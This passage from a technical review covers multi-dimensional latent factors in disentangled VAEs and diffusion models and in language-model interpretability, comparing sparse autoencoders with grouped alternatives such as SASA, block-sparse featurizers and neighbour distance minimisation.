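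Predicting a factor and changing it can require different directions. Suppose a group contains z₁ = size + position and z₂ = position. Size is z₁ − z₂, but raising z₁ by 1 and lowering z₂ by 1 changes position as well as size. To change size alone, the user must raise z₁ and leave z₂ fixed. Finding this direction requires knowing how both factors are encoded, so labels for size alone are not enough.

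The workshop paper also proposes penalising dependence within selected groups. This may separate independent factors, such as floor and wall colour in Shapes3D, but it could mix factors that depend on each other.

Users can avoid choosing axes by copying a whole group from one image to another. This transfers an object's complete colour, for example, but requires a source image with that colour. It also cannot separate two properties in the same group, such as a protected attribute and a legitimate one.

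### Recognising new combinations

In return, groups can represent factors that need more than one number, such as the background colours in CelebA. Grouping also weakens the trade-off between reconstruction and independence, because the extra penalty no longer applies to dependence within a group.

Yang and colleagues argued that vectors also help with compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar factors. They compared single-number and vector versions of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, as well as of SAE, which relies on its decoder's structure to separate factors, and VCT, which uses a transformer.

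As in the earlier accuracy results, simple predictors trained on a few labels had to recognise combinations absent from training. The table shows averages on Shapes3D over three random splits of the images, with five random seeds per split.

| Model | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors | R², single numbers | R², vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
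| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Vectors improved the predictions of all four models, even where DCI fell. The same was true on MPI3D, where R² rose from 0.55 to 0.87 for SAE and from 0.39 to 0.70 for VCT.

Yang and colleagues tested whether extra dimensions automatically raise the scores by copying each number in a trained code several times. The scores did not change. But copying adds no information, while a model trained with larger vectors can store more, so the test does not rule out that this extra capacity raises the scores.

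Another of their experiments suggests that this extra capacity matters more than the grouping. They varied the vector size from 1 to 64 and compared the results with ordinary autoencoders of the same total size, from 10 to 640 dimensions. Predictions generally improved with size for the ordinary autoencoders too, which had no groups. Methods for separating factors improved regression but made classification worse.

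The test is also fairly easy. Each image in Shapes3D has 51 neighbours that differ from it in only one factor. If the training set is a random tenth of the images, about 99.5% of the test images have at least one such neighbour in it.

### Generating new combinations

A model that can recognise the factors in an image may still be unable to generate an image from them. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained decoders to draw a bright spot at a given position (x, y). The training positions formed a square ring, so training covered every value of x and y but not the combinations in the centre.

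The decoders received the correct coordinates, so no encoder could have mixed them. Each coordinate was a vector with a peak at the right place in one version and a single number in another. Both versions largely failed in the centre, and often drew several spots instead of one at the new position. They appeared to combine training images that shared the new position's x with training images that shared its y.

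Liang and colleagues traced the failure to the decoder's later layers, which mixed the two coordinates again. They measured this mixing with

1 − |∂f/∂x · ∂f/∂y| / ( |∂f/∂x|² + |∂f/∂y|² )

where f is the output of a layer. The value is 1 when the coordinates act orthogonally, the condition Simon and colleagues use to define separate factors. Generalisation improved when Liang and colleagues changed the architecture or training data so that the network had to turn each coordinate into an image pattern of its own.

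*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) repeated the test on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. Standard decoders again made large errors in the missing region. A new architecture, the vector network, made much smaller errors there and still performed well on familiar positions. The input was a low-dimensional code for the two coordinates, so the improvement came from the network rather than from a larger code.

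### Vectors in diffusion models

A code can also guide a diffusion model as it removes noise from an image. In *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024) encode an image as 20 vectors, or tokens. Cross-attention lets each part of the image draw on the tokens most relevant to it.

The table shows DCI scores on Shapes3D for two encoders. The first outputs one number per token and expands it into a vector of 32 numbers, while the second outputs the vectors directly.

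| Version | One number per token | Vector per token |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.969 | 0.900 |
| Without cross-attention | 0.637 | 0.520 |
| Without diffusion | 0.178 | 0.246 |

Single numbers did slightly better than vectors in the full model, but removing diffusion or cross-attention had a much larger effect than changing the encoder. Yang, Lan and colleagues suggest that the single number acts as a useful bottleneck. The comparison may also disadvantage vectors, because they were compressed with principal component analysis before scoring, which may have discarded useful information.

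*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a DCI disentanglement of 0.977 on Shapes3D for a later model with tokens of 16 numbers. This model also computes each token from a single number, so a token can only move along a curve in its 16-dimensional space and has no more room for a factor such as colour than a single number has. The high score is therefore not evidence that the model represents factors in several dimensions.

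Chi and colleagues also varied the number of tokens. On MPI3D-toy, which has seven factors, increasing the number from 10 to 30 raised disentanglement from 0.649 to 0.757 but lowered completeness from 0.609 to 0.573. If each token counts as one dimension, the completeness score with 10 tokens corresponds to a factor spread evenly over about 2.5 tokens, and the score with 30 corresponds to one spread evenly over about 4.3. As in the four-valued example, each token can be specific to one factor even when several tokens share that factor.

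Theory has begun to cover diffusion models with multi-dimensional factors. *Can Diffusion Models Disentangle?* (Wang, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions for recovering latent subspaces and estimates how much data this requires. Its experiments include changing the voice in speech recordings.

Requiring vectors to be independent can also be too strict. *DiffSDA* (2025) describes a video model with one vector for what stays the same throughout a video and others for what changes. The paper compares generating these vectors jointly and independently, using videos of celebrities speaking. The Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much generated videos differ from real ones, was 65.23 for joint generation and 75.03 for independent generation. This suggests that the constant and changing factors depend on each other, although the independent version also used two separate networks.

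### Fair comparisons

To test whether grouping itself helps, the grouped model and the single-dimension model should have the same total number of dimensions, as in the CelebA comparison by Li and colleagues. But a model with four groups can put at most four factors in separate groups, so it may be at a disadvantage if the data have more.

Comparing models with equal numbers of groups avoids this limit and can test whether factors need more than one number. However, ten 64-dimensional vectors can hold much more information than ten single numbers, so an ungrouped model with 640 dimensions is a necessary control.

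Models of equal size can store different amounts of information. A Gaussian dimension with a total variance of 1 and encoder noise of standard deviation σ carries −ln σ nats. One dimension with σ = 0.1 carries 2.3 nats, the same as two independent dimensions with σ = 0.32. Researchers can equalise the amount of information across models by adjusting the weight of the KL term.

The VAEs in the 2023 comparison did not meet this condition, because Yang and colleagues divided the KL term by the number of dimensions in each vector. With 64 dimensions, the penalty for storing a nat was therefore only a 64th of that in a model that uses single numbers instead of vectors, which could explain much of the improvement in prediction.

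The scores must also not penalise a model for spreading a factor across a group of dimensions. If each of ten factors is spread evenly over its own 64-dimensional vector, completeness is 0.36, even though the separation is perfect. Adding up the contributions within each vector before computing the entropy raises completeness to 1. Such group-level scores are comparable only between models with similar numbers of groups, because a model with a single group containing every dimension has no other group to lower its group-MIG.

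Eastwood and colleagues add two measures to DCI: the size of the code and how powerful a predictor needs to be to use it. The second can favour codes that represent a factor with a group of dimensions. If hue is a single angle from 0 to 360 degrees, reds lie at both ends of the scale, so a linear predictor cannot compute how close a hue is to red. If hue is a point on a circle, one coordinate can give this directly.

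## Multi-dimensional features in language models

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models work internally, have a similar dispute about whether a feature can need more than one dimension. Features, such as "this word is a month", play the role in language models that latent factors play in images. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which every layer changes. The list at a given layer is called an activation, and in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it has 768 numbers. Researchers try to split these activations into features.

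### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is unrelated to the image model of the same abbreviation in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. Its encoder turns an activation h into a code z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Unlike a typical VAE, an SAE has far more latent dimensions than input dimensions, for example 16,384 for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations. Training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. Some SAEs add an ℓ1 penalty, λ(|z₁| + … + |zₙ|), to the reconstruction error. Others, called TopK SAEs, keep only the k largest values. Each latent dimension has a single direction, so SAEs suit features that vary in strength along one line. The assumption that all features are like this is part of the linear representation hypothesis.

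SAEs therefore aim for one dimension per feature, as full disentanglement does, but they rely on sparsity instead of independence. If two latent dimensions are each active on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength, the ℓ1 penalty is the same whether they are always active together, never active together or independent. Their total correlation, however, is 0.08 bits if they are always active together and zero if they are independent.

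### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if a rotation and shift can split it into parts that are either independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. The first condition resembles the one in independent subspace analysis. A dog's breed, with a separate direction for each breed, meets only the second. Because one breed rules out the others, the directions are dependent, so group-wise independence would keep them together, whereas Engels and colleagues treat them as separate features.

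One search for irreducible features clustered the decoder directions of trained sparse autoencoders by angle and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. On a combined score for irreducibility, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th out of 1,000 clusters.

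Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use such circles, with prompts like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

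They found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues have since found curves for age, temperature and colour in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's output smoothly.

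### Why a standard SAE splits a circle

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two reasons why SAEs break up such features. The first is geometric. Suppose a feature fills a circle and only one latent dimension can be active at a time. Each direction can reproduce only the points on its own line, so the SAE needs many lines to cover the circle. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 16 evenly spaced lines, and keeping it below 1% takes 158. For a feature with d dimensions and k active directions, where k is less than d, the required number grows at least in proportion to

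(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the feature's radius and ε the permitted error. If k is at least d, the problem disappears. Two perpendicular directions with positive and negative values can reach every point on the circle. A TopK SAE with 64 active dimensions could often spare two for a circle, so the bound matters only when other features use up the rest.

The second reason is that extra directions can reduce the ℓ1 penalty even when two are enough to represent the feature. Coding the point (0.71, 0.71) exactly with the two axes takes values that add up to 1.41, but a third direction along the diagonal needs only a value of 1, the point's distance from the centre. With λ = 0.1, this third direction reduces the lowest possible loss (half the squared error plus the penalty) from 0.131 to 0.095. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average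 loss if the feature is spread evenly over a circle or sphere and λ is small enough. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active values, not their size.

Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs cover each curve with many redundant directions, some responding to a narrow stretch of it and others to a wide one. They call this mixture "dilution". Moving an activation along only one of these directions tends to push it off the curve, just as changing one coordinate of a hue moves it off its circle.

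### Features that change with the random seed

If many sets of directions can represent a circle equally well, different training runs may find different sets. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random initialisation. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if its cosine similarity to some direction in that run was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). About 52% of the directions recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10%, the unstable directions, recurred in at most 5%. The unstable directions were active less often, and removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the language model's predictions. With longer training, their share fell and levelled off at about 8%.

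The subspace spanned by the unstable directions was more reproducible than the directions themselves. Its main axes in one run captured most of the variation among the unstable directions in other runs. In a synthetic test that shows how this can happen, 80 of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 shared a plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 recurred in only about a quarter of runs. Even so, the region containing those 20 was more consistent across runs than expected by chance.

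This is weak evidence for small groups such as the calendar circles. In GPT-2, the unstable directions together had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the variance of unrelated directions. Stable directions also need not be one-dimensional features. If every run covers a circle with four evenly spaced directions, each direction is within 45 degrees of one in any other run, so all of them would count as stable wherever the runs had placed them.

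The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, accurate reconstruction alone cannot determine the feature directions. VAEs have the same identifiability problem.

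In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the view that features are single directions. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latent dimensions had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their features.

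Peng and colleagues also prove that the most efficient set of directions is unique if every combination of up to a certain number of features occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. Like factorised support, this condition concerns which combinations are possible and does not require the features to be independent. The theorem also assumes that every small set of directions is linearly independent, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. It therefore does not apply to a circle covered by three or more directions, so single-direction features and circular ones can exist in the same model.

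### Groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), applies sparsity to groups of directions. The version for GPT-2 works in three steps:

1. The encoder computes six values for each of 4,096 groups.
2. The model keeps the 20 groups whose values have the greatest overall length and sets the others to zero.
3. The decoder adds up the contributions of the active groups.

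Individual values within a group carry no ℓ1 penalty, so extra directions no longer reduce the loss in that way. A separate penalty on the singular values of each group's encoder–decoder map shrinks dimensions the group does not need. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when only one feature is present and it is spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution puts it in exactly one group. Their proof does not cover several features at once, which is the normal case in a language model.

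The table compares SASA with the best of three standard SAEs on each measure, using the same number of directions. "Absorption" means that a concept's main latent dimensions fail to respond and others represent it instead. The concept families include weekdays, countries and colours.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Best standard SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
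| Full absorption, first letters of words | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA splits concepts less, but its reconstructions are slightly worse and its groups are harder to describe in words. The result for concept families partly reflects the scoring, which evaluates SASA on groups of six directions but a standard SAE on single directions. With groups of two, SASA's family absorption rises to 43.4%, close to that of the best standard SAE. The prediction test is fairer because it allows SASA one group and a standard SAE up to six directions.

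SASA's groups also affect what a model writes. In Mistral 7B, removing the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name as the next word from 86.1% to 40.9%. But one group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, so a group can contain more than one circle.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced a similar model for vision, the block-sparse featurizer. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested it on synthetic data with 64 straight and 64 curved features, four of them active in each sample. The table shows how much of each feature's variation the methods recovered (R²) when features were active independently and when some tended to occur together.

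| Method | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single directions | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, directions grouped after training (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping an SAE's directions by how often they are active together works less well when separate features are correlated. The block-sparse featurizer avoids this problem because it does not use correlations to form its groups. It still split some features between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. Its three-dimensional blocks could also merge up to three straight features. When Jerpelea and Ananthram included blocks of one, two and three dimensions, training failed to match the blocks to the features. Users therefore have to choose the group sizes in advance, as with most grouped VAEs.

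### Subspaces from nearest neighbours

The method closest to group-wise independence is neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), from Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. It divides the activation space into perpendicular subspaces and finds their sizes during training:

1. Rotate the activations with a learned matrix and divide the new coordinates into small groups of equal size.
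2. Within each group, find the nearest neighbour of each activation.
3. Adjust the rotation to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of groups, divide it by their total number of dimensions, and merge pairs above a threshold. Stop when no such pair is left.

Suppose activations encode both a weekday and a month. They form seven clusters in a subspace for the weekday and twelve in a subspace for the month, but they can form 84 in a subspace that mixes the two. With the same number of activations, points in the mixed subspace are usually further from their nearest neighbours.

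Short distances to neighbours also indicate low entropy. The between-group total correlation is the sum of the groups' entropies minus the entropy of the whole activation. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the groups' entropies lowers the dependence between them. NDM only approximately minimises this dependence, because it minimises the distances themselves, while the standard entropy estimate uses their logarithms. As with linear ICA, the dependence that remains after the rotation helps show which dimensions belong together.

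Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on a small network that stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one feature active in each group. NDM found two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group. It also found the correct number of subspaces for four groups of unequal size, but its results were only approximately right in tests with 160 and 400 features.

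Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 using five pieces of information whose role in the model was already known, such as the previous word or the name of a sentence's subject. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a different sentence and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The coefficient is 0 for an even spread and close to 1 if a single subspace has all the effect. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of SAE directions, 0.38 for the better version of principal component analysis and 0.21 for random subspaces. The comparison favors NDM somewhat, because Huang and Hahn chose its settings using the same tests.

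In another experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B received prompts containing a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model then completed a sentence about the prize with either the false answer from the prompt or the correct one from its training. A 256-dimensional subspace affected only the use of stored knowledge, and a 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying from the prompt.

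These experiments show that subspaces can have distinct functions, but not that they are statistically independent. For example, one subspace in GPT-2 records the previous word and another the topic, but in ordinary text the previous word is often a clue to the topic. The estimated mutual information between subspaces fell during training, but NDM accepts any dependence below its threshold. It also compares subspaces only in pairs, so it would miss an exclusive-or among three. SASA and the block-sparse featurizer have no penalty on dependence between groups. If months and weekdays have separate groups, both groups can be active whenever a text gives a full date.
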